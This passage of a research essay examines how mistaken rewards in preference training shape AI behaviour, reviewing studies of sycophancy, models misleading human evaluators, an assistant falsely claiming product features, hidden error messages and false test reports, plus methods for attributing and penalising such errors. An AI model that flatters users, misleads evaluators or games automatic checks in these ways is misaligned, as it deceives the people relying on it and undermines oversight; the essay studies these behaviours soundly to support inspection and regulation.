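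| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Preference for the more agreeable answer, in percentage points, as measured by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.*

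Overall, evaluators favoured agreement only slightly, and ties were the most common result. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, so those rewards seem deserved. The exception was Chatbot Arena, whose voters strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel.

Some of those votes were probably mistaken. A voter who wrongly thinks he treated his sister fairly may reward an answer that confirms it because he believes it. Another may suspect that he behaved badly and want comfort anyway. The study measures the preference for a feature separately for cases where the feature was warranted and cases where it wasn't, which is far more useful than a single measure of bias. But it doesn't establish what the voters believed, and an AI grader judged which moral claims were invalid.

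Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that training on a dataset full of valid claims can correctly reward agreement and still teach a model that agreeing generally earns reward. If so, an assistant could learn to endorse false claims even though every reward it received was correct. An inspector who looked only for mistaken rewards would find nothing wrong with its training history.

### Evaluators who were wrong

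To show that evaluators were wrong, a researcher needs an independent way to know which answers were right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers of varying assertiveness and complexity and asked people to mark the errors in them. They found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements about errors. People also preferred more assertive answers, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The distorted judgements are closer to a mistaken reward than a preference for assertiveness alone would be, because tone changed how people judged the errors.

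In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors occur. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) They hired 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to check programs. The question checkers had three minutes per item to decide which of two options was correct. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues took the correct verdicts from people who had answered the questions without a time limit, and from an average of 34 tests per program.

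Each group judged a model's answers from before and after preference training, on 250 items per task. The researchers ran the question task with two reward models.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval of the models' answers rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward model, people's acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Taken at face value, the experiment shows that evaluators made errors and that training made those errors more frequent.

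The second of those conclusions is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In their longer account, they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

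Their criticism is mainly about how the models were trained, so it applies less directly to the error rates from before training. Even then, the question checkers were wrong nearly half the time, only slightly better than guessing between two options. But they were judging hard questions in a hurry, and the figures don't carry over to easy questions or to evaluators with better tools.

These figures also aren't rates of mistaken reward. Wen and colleagues trained their models on other signals, so the evaluators' errors in this part of the study didn't reinforce anything. The evaluators also judged answers one at a time, whereas a mistaken reward has to give one answer an advantage over another.

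### When training amplifies the error

Liang and colleagues studied a case in which evaluators had little chance of being right. Their assistant recommended products to shoppers who could see only the prices, while it had some or all of the product details. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product either had the feature the shopper wanted, lacked it, or had an entry for that feature that the assistant couldn't see. They then compared a model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

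| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

*Results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model.*

The researchers found that the main change was in how closely the model's claims followed its beliefs, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The model hadn't become confused about the products. More than 80% of its responses now earned the top satisfaction rating.

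This is strong evidence of amplification, and mistaken rewards are the likely cause, because a shopper who can't see the features has to take the assistant's word for them. The results in *RLHS* support that explanation. When evaluators saw simulated outcomes before rating, the trained assistants gave users substantially more useful advice and satisfaction stayed high. However, the shop was built so that evaluators couldn't check the assistant's claims, so it is a poor guide to how often mistakes occur in ordinary preference data.

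AI judges can cause a similar problem without being fooled. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under instructions that emphasised the value, and again under instructions that favoured its opposite.

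Inappropriate agreement was more common when the instructions emphasised any of the 20 values, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap was only 0.3 points after ten steps, so training amplified it. But the researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

A judge that follows such instructions can correctly identify the user's mistake and still reward an answer that leaves it uncorrected. The corrected evaluator has the same aims and would give the same reward, so the reward isn't mistaken. A developer could therefore lower its measured share of mistaken rewards by writing the fault into the instructions. A drafter might want to prohibit this separately.

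Sycophancy can appear before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it on three benchmarks in three open models, giving nine comparisons. The models' developers had released a copy from every stage of training. After the models had been trained to imitate worked examples, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%.

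These comparisons concern amplification and don't show whether any evaluator was wrong. But they do mean an inspector can't assume that mistaken rewards created a behaviour just because the rewards exist. Working out whether they did is part of tracing the rewards' effect on the trained model.

### Whether almost every behaviour was partly rewarded by mistake

None of these studies counts the mistaken rewards in a preference dataset. The claim that mistaken rewards partly shaped almost every preference-trained behaviour is therefore inferred from evidence that evaluators make errors and from the large number of rewards involved.

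For broad behaviours, there is strong reason to infer that some rewards were mistaken. In the HH-RLHF sample, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of 18,060 comparisons, or about 6,400 times. If each of those rewards had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being mistaken, independently of the others, the chance that none was mistaken would be below 0.2%. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were often wrong even before training, so the error rate is probably higher than one in a thousand for any behaviour that evaluators struggle to check.

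The claim is weaker for narrow behaviours. If training rewarded a behaviour 30 times and 1% of such rewards are mistaken, the chance of at least one mistake is only 26%. The claim is also weaker where the evaluator can see everything that matters. For example, an evaluator who prefers answers in French or in numbered lists has little to get wrong, unless the language or format changes what she believes about the content.

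Many of the rewards for agreeing with users look deserved, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that mistakes supplied most of the reinforcement for that behaviour. In the simulated shop, mistakes probably did supply most of it. A single error rate for all preference training would hide that difference, so the inspector needs a separate estimate for each behaviour type.

### When rewards come from automatic checks

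Developers also train models on rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program against a set of tests or comparing a mathematics answer with a known solution. Writing style and flattery don't affect these checks, and their results are usually consistent, which removes most of the noise. Their mistakes come from what they don't examine. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, so a program could earn the reward while failing some of the other tests.

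A set of tests has no beliefs, so if the definition of mistaken reward requires a belief, a program that exploits a gap in the tests falls outside the prohibition. A drafter could include these cases by also counting a reward as mistaken when the check certifies something false. The mistakes would then be distributed differently from human ones, because the same gap lets the same kind of wrong program through every time. The error share may be close to zero for most behaviour types and close to 100% for one that depends on the gap. Re-judging becomes easier, because an inspector can run a fuller set of tests on every rewarded program instead of asking experts about a sample, though the fuller set may also have gaps.

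Automatic checks also leave part of the output unexamined. Suppose the coding assistant writes a working program and falsely claims to have measured its speed. The program passes its tests, and the reward reinforces the whole output, including the false claim. The claim wasn't rewarded for misleading anyone, because nobody believed it, but the assistant may still learn to make it.

Yang and colleagues' figures give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Two of their models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained with automatically checked rewards after preference training. Sycophancy scores rose during that stage in five of the six comparisons. Most of the increases were small, but OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. If the automatically checked rewards caused that rise, they did so without any evaluator being flattered.

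## Tracing how far mistaken rewards shaped the behaviour

An inspector with a list of mistaken rewards doesn't know how much they changed the model. The mistakes may have created a behaviour, strengthened one that sound rewards would have produced anyway, or made no visible difference. To find out, the inspector has to compare the trained model with the one that training would have produced without the mistakes, either by training that second model or by estimating what it would do.

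### How one mistake spreads

Evaluators never see most of the answers that earn rewards, because the reward model scores them instead. One mistaken choice by an evaluator can therefore change the score of every answer that the reward model treats as similar.

Suppose a simple reward model adds up points for features such as correctness, clarity and a confident tone. An evaluator wrongly picks a confident answer over a hedged one. Fitting the model to her choice raises the points for every feature that only the chosen answer had, including the confident tone. If the assistant later writes 100,000 answers, half of them confident, her mistake slightly raises the scores of 50,000 answers, many of them on subjects she never considered.

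An evaluator's mistake has more effect on the reward model when the model had given the mistaken choice a low probability. Under the model's formula, each comparison changes the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model already gave to the evaluator's choice. A mistake with a P of 95% therefore moves the scores a tenth as far as one with a P of 50%, since 1 − P is 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

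In reinforcement learning, too, a reward can influence behaviour in situations other than the one where it was given. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) tracked how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential training records were those that paired slowing down with a good result, whatever the traffic. Later, they were records from situations similar to the one under study.

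### Retraining with corrected labels

The most direct method is to replace each mistaken choice with the corrected evaluator's choice and retrain the model from the same starting point. The effect of the mistakes is the difference in how often the two models show the behaviour. The inspector needs the full set of comparisons, a copy of the model from before preference training, the training code, and a corrected choice for every mistake on the list.

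Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this on a reward model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed 4.17% of the choices so that the more sycophantic answer won. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on this data, picked out suspect comparisons by a method described below, reversed those, and trained the model again. They tested each version on 171 new comparisons in which people had preferred the less sycophantic answer.

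| Training data | Accuracy on the fresh comparisons |
|---|---|
| With planted errors | 55.6% |
| After reversing as many suspects as there were planted errors | 62.0% |
| After reversing half as many again | 71.9% |
| Original choices, with no planted errors | 62.6% |

The third version did better than the one trained on the original choices. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed biases already in the data. But reversing sound choices could produce the same improvement, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on comparisons where people had preferred the more sycophantic answer. An inspector who corrects too many choices will overstate the effect of the mistakes.

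In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained a complete language model, OLMo 2 7B. Its developer had published the 378,341 comparisons used for preference training, in which GPT-4o had graded answers from 20 models. The training had given OLMo a flaw. It refused harmful requests, but complied about 7.6% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the comparisons by how much each appeared to contribute to this flaw. When they swapped the winner and loser in the top 30,000 and retrained the model, compliance fell to 1.7%.

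But when Xiao and Aranguri swapped 30,000 comparisons at random, compliance still fell to 5.0%, a reduction of 35%. Much of the improvement from targeted swaps may therefore have come from disturbing the data in general. Accuracy on mathematics problems also dropped, from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the swaps were random or targeted. An inspector needs controls like these to interpret the result, but each one requires another full training run, which is why Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour in depth.

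They also chose the 30,000 comparisons by their link to the behaviour, without checking what GPT-4o had believed. In the top-ranked comparisons, the winning answer typically complied with a harmful request that the losing answer refused. GPT-4o may have recognised this and still given the winning answer the higher mark, in which case the reward was bad but not mistaken. An inspector applying the selection-history test would have to choose the comparisons by re-judging them.

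### Removing the mistaken comparisons

Removing mistaken comparisons and retraining takes the same data and computing, but nobody has to supply corrected choices. When Xiao and Aranguri removed their top 30,000 comparisons, compliance fell by about 63%, to 2.9%, with no loss on the mathematics problems. Removing random sets of three different sizes gave compliance rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%. Unrelated changes to the data can evidently move the result by about a percentage point, which could hide a small contribution from mistaken rewards.

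Removing flagged rewards also leaves fewer errors than reversing them when the list is unreliable. In the earlier re-judging example, 93 of 1,000 rewards were mistaken, and the re-judges flagged 120, of which 75 were mistaken. Reversing all 120 would correct 75 choices but make 45 correct ones wrong, leaving 63 wrong choices in 1,000, or 6.3%. Removing all 120 would leave 18 wrong choices in 880, or 2.0%.

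Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets and found a similar advantage in removing suspect comparisons rather than reversing them. One method scored the answers with six reward models and flagged a comparison if most of them gave the rejected answer the higher score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removing the flagged comparisons raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, as measured by a separate reward model. Reversing them instead lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged comparisons from another dataset and found that many had vague prompts, which tend to produce two poor answers, so reversing the choice couldn't help. They also found that some of the original choices were right.

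Yeh and Li had no independent record of which choices were wrong, so they couldn't measure how many mistakes each method caught. They were also looking for the treatment that produces the best model, whereas an inspector wants to know what the model would have been like without the mistakes. A corrected evaluator would have rewarded the other answer in the comparisons that fooled the real one, and removing those comparisons leaves that reward out.

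### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. Min and colleagues calculate it as

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ describes how the model's error on that comparison changes with each parameter, and ∇L describes the same for a small set of test comparisons. H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. If the result is positive, giving the comparison more weight would increase the test error. To look for sycophancy, the inspector uses test comparisons in which a helpful answer beat a flattering one. Training comparisons with high influence are then the ones that pushed the reward model towards flattery.

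The inspector needs access to the reward model's parameters and the training comparisons, but doesn't have to retrain anything. Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours for the preparation and 92 seconds for the influence calculation on 100,000 comparisons. About 50 test comparisons were enough, though accuracy dropped when they came from a different dataset. Given a planted error and an ordinary comparison, the method ranked the error as more suspicious 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would score 50%.

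Those figures look less impressive when errors are rare. Only about 626 of the 15,000 comparisons in the sycophancy experiment contained planted errors. To catch 80% of them, an inspector would also have to flag 51% of the rest, or about 7,300 comparisons. About 6% of the flagged comparisons would then contain planted errors. Some of the other flagged comparisons may have contained genuine mistakes from the original data, but probably not most of them.

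The method did better at finding the worst cases. Min and colleagues searched the original HH-RLHF data for length bias and had people review the 100 most suspicious comparisons. The reviewers judged 47 of the choices wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100. Influence scores can therefore help an inspector decide what to re-judge first, but they are poor for counting mistakes. Min and colleagues also warn that the estimates may become less accurate for larger models, and checking them against exact calculations isn't feasible at that scale.

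Xiao and Aranguri rank comparisons by the model's internal activity instead. They run an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't through the original model, average the activity for each, and subtract one average from the other. They do the same for the winning and losing answers in every training comparison. Comparisons rank highest when their difference points in the same direction as the behaviour's. They estimate that ranking the whole OLMo dataset this way costs about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method related to influence functions and $500 for using a language model as a judge.

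The rankings differ, though. The $320 method worked better when Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 comparisons, but the $30 method worked better when they removed 30,000. With the $320 method, removing 12,000 comparisons cut compliance to 3.1%, while removing 30,000 cut it only to 5.8%. Hu and colleagues found that removing every record with a harmful score often worked less well than removing only some, probably because the influences of separate records don't simply add up. An inspector therefore can't calculate an error share by adding the influence scores of the mistaken rewards.

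Tracing the effect of mistaken rewards is also harder in reinforcement learning, because each reward affects which outputs the model produces next. Suppose mistaken rewards in one round raise the share of false test reports from 1% to 2%. If the model writes 10,000 outputs in the next round, 200 will be false reports instead of 100, and all 200 can be rewarded. An analysis of the second round would attribute any further change in behaviour to those 200 outputs, even though the first round's mistaken rewards caused half of them.

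Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by tracing influence within a single round. They used their method to filter the training of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which then needed less than half as many rounds to outperform ordinary training at avoiding toxic text. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses influence scores, which it treats as approximate, to filter a language model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Such scores can improve training without being accurate enough to support a finding of deception. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", so it can't establish what the model would have done without a given set of rewards.

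In one study of a simple grid game, the most harmful records were often ones where the training algorithm had overrated a poor move. No evaluator was misled in those cases, so an inspector who finds similar errors shouldn't count them as mistaken rewards.

### Splitting the score into features

An inspector can also examine which qualities of an answer raise its score from the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025) both build reward models around a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to find differences between answers. The autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words, and a final layer turns those features into a score. Both designs learn from preference data, and *SparseRM* has far fewer trainable parameters than a conventional reward model.

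Suppose such a model gives an explanation 3.0 points: 1.8 for naming a specific fault, 0.7 for clear structure and 0.5 for a confident tone. The tone supplies a sixth of the score, but the error share could be smaller, because evaluators may have had good reasons to reward confidence. To isolate the effect of mistakes, the inspector could refit the final layer on corrected choices. If the tone then earns 0.2 points and nothing else changes, mistakes account for 0.3 points, or a tenth of the original score.

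This takes much less computation than retraining a language model, but it doesn't show how the assistant would have behaved if trained on the corrected score. If the developer used a conventional reward model, the inspector would also have to build an interpretable substitute, which might score some answers differently.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for features in the preference data. The method groups comparisons by topic and ranks the features that evaluators' choices favour or penalise in each group, keeping only effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. It might show, for example, that evaluators' choices favour confidence in medical answers but not in coding. These results are hypotheses about what a model learns from the data. To test one, an inspector could use a technique from *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which strengthens or weakens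 a feature inside a working model. If strengthening a "confidence" feature makes the answers more confident, the feature affects behaviour, but the inspector would still have to find out whether mistaken rewards gave it that role.

### Behaviour that was already there

A base model learns from human-written text, which includes plenty of flattery and confident error. Preference training can't have created a behaviour that the model already showed, so the inspector should measure it in copies saved before and after that stage. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their models came before preference training. Xiao and Aranguri found the opposite for OLMo's flaw, since the earlier copy almost never complied with harmful requests, with or without the added instruction.

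The earlier copy in both studies had already learned to imitate worked examples, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of that stage from the effect of pretraining. To do that, the inspector would have to test the base model as well.

A before-and-after comparison can also understate the effect of mistaken rewards. Suppose an assistant falsely reports passing tests 10% of the time before preference training and 12% afterwards. If training with a corrected evaluator would have cut the rate to 2%, mistaken rewards account for ten of the twelve percentage points. The comparison seems to show that they account for at most two, because it leaves out the eight-point reduction they prevented.

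### Measuring how far the evaluator overestimates an answer

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave an early mathematical account of how evaluators' false beliefs shape a trained model. Their evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log of the assistant's work. If G is the true value of what the assistant did and G_obs is the value the evaluator expects after seeing the log, the overestimation error is

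E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

The underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues average each error over everything the model tends to do.

Suppose working code with a true test report is worth 10 points to the evaluator, an honest admission that the tests didn't run is worth 4, and a false test report is worth 1. She can't tell true test reports from false ones but believes that 90% are true, so she values any test report at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 points. If the report is false, she overestimates its value by 8.1 points, and training favours it over the honest admission by 9.1 to 4. Training would favour the false report as long as she believed that more than a third of test reports were true.

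Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the assistant learns during training to hide errors. In their simulation, the level of suspicion at which the assistant switched between hiding errors and leaving them visible matched the theory's prediction.

They say that a model shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference model, if its average overestimation error is higher and it also looks better to the evaluator. Their reference is a model that is best by true value. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, a model that looks best to the evaluator but isn't must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification*, or both, relative to a model that is best but doesn't look it. Overjustification means giving up real value so that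 the evaluator won't underrate the work, for example by filling a log with detail she would rather not read.

The reference model makes this definition more discriminating than the any-contribution standard, because it excludes the overestimation error that even a truly optimal model can have. But any increase above the reference is enough, however small, so Lang and colleagues don't say how much error makes an output deceptive either. Their proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators who choose according to a formula like the reward model's, which they admit is false in practice. An inspector examining a real assistant would have to estimate both the true value of its work and what evaluators believed about it.

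Overestimation doesn't always produce a mistaken reward. If an evaluator overrates an answer by two points but the alternative is five points worse, she would still choose the same answer with full information.

### A ledger for two behaviours

An inspector who can't retrain the model can still keep a ledger of evaluators' mistaken choices. The invented figures below cover two behaviours of one assistant, unhedged confidence (behaviour A) and praise for the user's plan (behaviour B). For each, evaluators made 1,000 comparisons in which only one of the two answers showed the behaviour. An evaluator can be mistaken when she rejects the answer that shows the behaviour (a loss) as well as when she chooses it (a win). For instance, she may reject a confident, correct answer because she wrongly thinks it is false.

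| | A: unhedged confidence | B: praise for the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 700 | 550 |
| Losses | 300 | 450 |
| Mistaken wins | 150 | 60 |
| Mistaken losses | 30 | 0 |
| **Result with a corrected evaluator** | **580 to 420** | **490 to 510** |
| Result with mistaken comparisons removed | 550 to 270 | 490 to 450 |
| Score lead implied by the recorded result | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| Score lead implied by the corrected result | +0.32 | −0.04 |

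*The score leads come from the reward model's formula and assume that the answers' other qualities balance out.*

To correct the result, the inspector turns each mistaken win into a loss and each mistaken loss into a win. Behaviour A then has 700 − 150 + 30 = 580 wins, and behaviour B has 550 − 60 = 490. If the inspector removed the mistaken comparisons instead, B would have won a narrow majority of its remaining comparisons.

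For A, mistaken wins make up 21% of all wins, but correcting the record cuts the score lead by 62%, because the lead depends on the balance between wins and losses and each correction turns a win into a loss.

The ledger gives every comparison equal weight and leaves out anything the model learned before preference training. It also relies on the inspector having identified every mistake correctly, which matters most for B. If re-judges were wrong about 11 of the 60 B wins they flagged as mistaken, the corrected result would be 501 to 499 in B's favour.

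## Proportional standards: letting deceptiveness rise with the error share

An inspector with a ledger of mistaken choices can estimate how much evaluators' errors contributed to a behaviour. A proportional standard makes the penalty rise with that amount. Suppose a developer pays a maximum fine of £1 million multiplied by the error share. It would pay £50,000 for the coding assistant's correct explanations, where 5% of the rewards were mistaken, and £900,000 for the false test reports, where 90% were.

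On such a scale, error shares of 49% and 51% lead to almost the same fine, so measurement errors do less harm than they would if guilt depended on crossing a threshold. In the re-judging example, chance left a range of 6.6% to 12.0%, which here would mean a fine of between £66,000 and £120,000. The scale also gives developers a reason to reduce evaluators' error rate, since cutting it from 5% to 1% should reduce the fine by about four-fifths.

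These advantages depend on the error share being a single number that different inspectors would calculate in the same way.

### Three shares from one ledger

The ledger covered unhedged confidence (behaviour A), which won 700 comparisons and lost 300, and praise for the user's plan (behaviour B), which won 550 and lost 450. An inspector could calculate an error share from the ledger in at least three ways.

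| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken wins as a share of all wins | 21% | 11% |
| Share of the winning margin that disappears if the inspector removes mistaken comparisons | 30% | 60% |
| Share of the winning margin that disappears if she corrects them | 60% | 120% |

Counting mistaken wins makes A look about twice as bad as B. Correcting the record makes B look twice as bad as A.

The share of wins that were mistaken is a true proportion, since mistaken wins can't outnumber wins, but it leaves out the losses. The winning margin includes them. Correcting the mistakes cuts A's margin from 400 to 160, a drop of 60%, and turns B's margin of 100 into a deficit of 20, a drop of 120%.

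B's error share is 120% because its 60 mistaken wins added 120 to its margin and everything else took 20 away, so the share can't be read as part of a whole. In the same way, one branch of a shop can earn 120% of the company's profit while another loses money. A drafter could cap the share at 100%, but that wouldn't help when the margin is tiny. If a behaviour wins 501 to 499 and one of its wins was mistaken, correcting that choice leaves a tie, so the error share is 100%. The developer would pay the maximum fine for one mistake in 1,000 comparisons.

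### Why the order of counting matters

Even a well-measured reward doesn't translate directly into behaviour. Developers usually penalise an assistant during training for drifting too far from its starting point. In the standard mathematical model of this process, training that reaches its optimum gives

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A higher β keeps the assistant closer to its earlier behaviour.

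If every answer either shows a behaviour or doesn't, the formula is simpler in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that an answer shows the behaviour divided by the probability that it doesn't. Any extra reward for the behaviour, divided by β, adds to the log-odds. Suppose an assistant starts by showing a behaviour half the time, which is a log-odds of 0. If the behaviour's true quality adds 2 and evaluators' errors add 1, the log-odds rise to 3 and the probability rises from 50% to 95.3%.

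The errors' share of that 45.3-point rise depends on which cause the inspector counts first. If she counts quality first, it raises the probability to 88.1%, and the errors add the last 7.2 points, or 16% of the rise. If she counts the errors first, they raise the probability to 73.1%, a gain of 23.1 points, or 51% of the rise. The cause she counts second gets less credit because a probability can't exceed 100%, so each cause adds less when the probability is already high.

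Retraining the assistant without the mistakes would reveal the 16%, because the sound rewards would still be there. She would have to train it on the mistakes alone to see the 51%.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint gain by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could be included. With two contributors there are only two orders, so the *Shapley value* of the errors is the average of 7.2 and 23.1 points, which is 15.1 points, or 33% of the rise. Shapley values always add up to the total, and a contributor that never adds anything has a value of zero.

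All of these figures also depend on conditions that have nothing to do with how often evaluators were wrong.

| Starting probability and β | Errors counted last | Errors counted first | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, original β | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| 1.8%, original β | 60% | 12% | 36% |
| 50%, β halved | 3% | 77% | 40% |

*Share of the rise in probability due to errors. The rewards are the same in every row.*

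When the behaviour starts rare, the errors get more credit if the inspector counts them last, because at low probabilities each successive reward of the same size raises the probability by more. Halving β doubles the effect of every reward on the log-odds. The Shapley average changes much less than the other two, which is an advantage for a regulator who wants a stable figure.

But the inspector can't learn from the average what the assistant would have done under any different training. The average also depends on how she groups the contributors. Suppose an evaluator approves the assistant's work only if the code is readable and she believes the tests passed. Neither reason is enough alone, so each gets a Shapley share of one half. If the developer persuades the inspector to split "readable code" into clear names and helpful comments, both of them necessary, the share of the evaluator's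 false belief that the tests passed falls to a third. A developer facing a fine could probably lower that share further by naming more necessary qualities.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of compute to calculate. With ten groups of rewards, the inspector would need to know how the assistant behaves under all 1,024 combinations, and nearly every combination would require its own training run. Exact values don't solve the problem with behaviour B, whose error share stays at about 120% because the other choices made the behaviour less likely.

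### Bricks, mortar and degrees of causation

Biologists have long argued about how to divide an effect between causes that work together. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. When causes interact, he argued, we can't assign them separate quantities in an individual case. The same problem arises with the evaluator who needs both readable code and a belief that the tests pass, because those two causes interact.

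Biologists often study variation across a population instead, and estimate how much of it is associated with differences in genes. An inspector could similarly compare many behaviour types and estimate how much of the variation in their frequency is associated with mistaken reward. Lewontin objected that biologists who use this method are answering a different question. The result depends on which genes and environments the population contains, and doesn't predict what an intervention would do. If evaluators' errors had boosted every behaviour type equally, they would account for none of the variation, yet correcting them might change every behaviour. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to single out genes or environment for credit in an individual case. For populations, Northcott rejects the usual analysis of variance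 as a measure of causal strength and proposes a replacement.

Lewontin allowed an exception for causes whose effects add up, so that each has the same effect regardless of the others. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a related contrast in 1988. We can calculate how much of the force on a particle is gravitational and how much is electrical, because each force has its own law and the two add together. We have no such laws for dividing a plant's height between its genes and its fertiliser.

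The earlier example fits the exception when measured in log-odds. The errors supply one of the three units, or a third, regardless of whether quality or error is added first and where the starting point is. A drafter could define the error share this way. But users experience how often an assistant does something, and one unit of log-odds can raise that frequency by 23 percentage points or by 7, depending on the starting point. The units also add up only because the example assumes that quality and error influence evaluators independently.

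Some philosophers doubt that one thing can ever be more of a cause than another. *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, uses the example of a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The dish contains more beans than cilantro, but a cook could replace the beans and not the cilantro. Which contributes more depends on whether we care about size or necessity. The errors' share in the log-odds example varies for much the same reason, since 51% measures what they could do alone and 16% measures what would be lost without them. *More of a Cause?* (2019), which considers whether a small causal contribution to a war could make civilians less liable for it, concludes that degrees of causation are an illusion.

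*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas 2022) defends the opposite view. We often rely on degrees of causation in ordinary thinking, for instance when we ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. The factories are an easy case, though, because their waste adds up. Alex Kaiserman has pointed out that "more of a cause" can mean several things, such as making more difference to an effect or to its probability. Kaiserman's position is probably the most useful for a drafter, who can write one meaning into the rule without claiming that it is the only correct one.

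### Why the deceived cases can get zero weight

The theory of signalling has a graded measure that might seem to suit a proportional standard. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) study models in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal decides what to do. Evolution or learning favours more successful behaviour. Their measure weights each state of the world by how much it helps keep both sides using the signal as they do.

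The calculation starts from a *baseline*, which is what each side would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and chose the best single action. For each state:

1. Work out how far each side's payoff exceeds its baseline when the receiver responds to the signal.
2. If both sides exceed it, take the smaller of the two amounts. Otherwise the state gets zero.
3. Multiply by the probability of that state, given the signal.

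The final step is to scale the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a monkey's alarm call means a snake is present 60% of the time and a wild dog 40% of the time. If responding benefits both sides by 5 units over baseline when there is a snake and 2.5 when there is a dog, multiplying each probability by its benefit gives 3 and 1. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.75 for snakes and 0.25 for dogs.

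In Shea and colleagues' example of deception, males signal their quality to females. High-quality males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males sometimes send it too, so half of these signals come from low-quality males. Females can't tell the senders apart and accept half of them, so half of the accepted signals also come from low-quality males. Even so, the low-quality state gets a weight of zero rather than 0.5.

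The female gets a baseline payoff of 1 from refusing a male, 2 from mating with a high-quality male, and 0 from mating with a low-quality one. She accepts half the time, so responding to the signal earns her an average of 1.5 when the male is high-quality and 0.5 when he isn't. The low-quality cases leave her below her baseline, so she keeps responding only because the signal is sometimes true.

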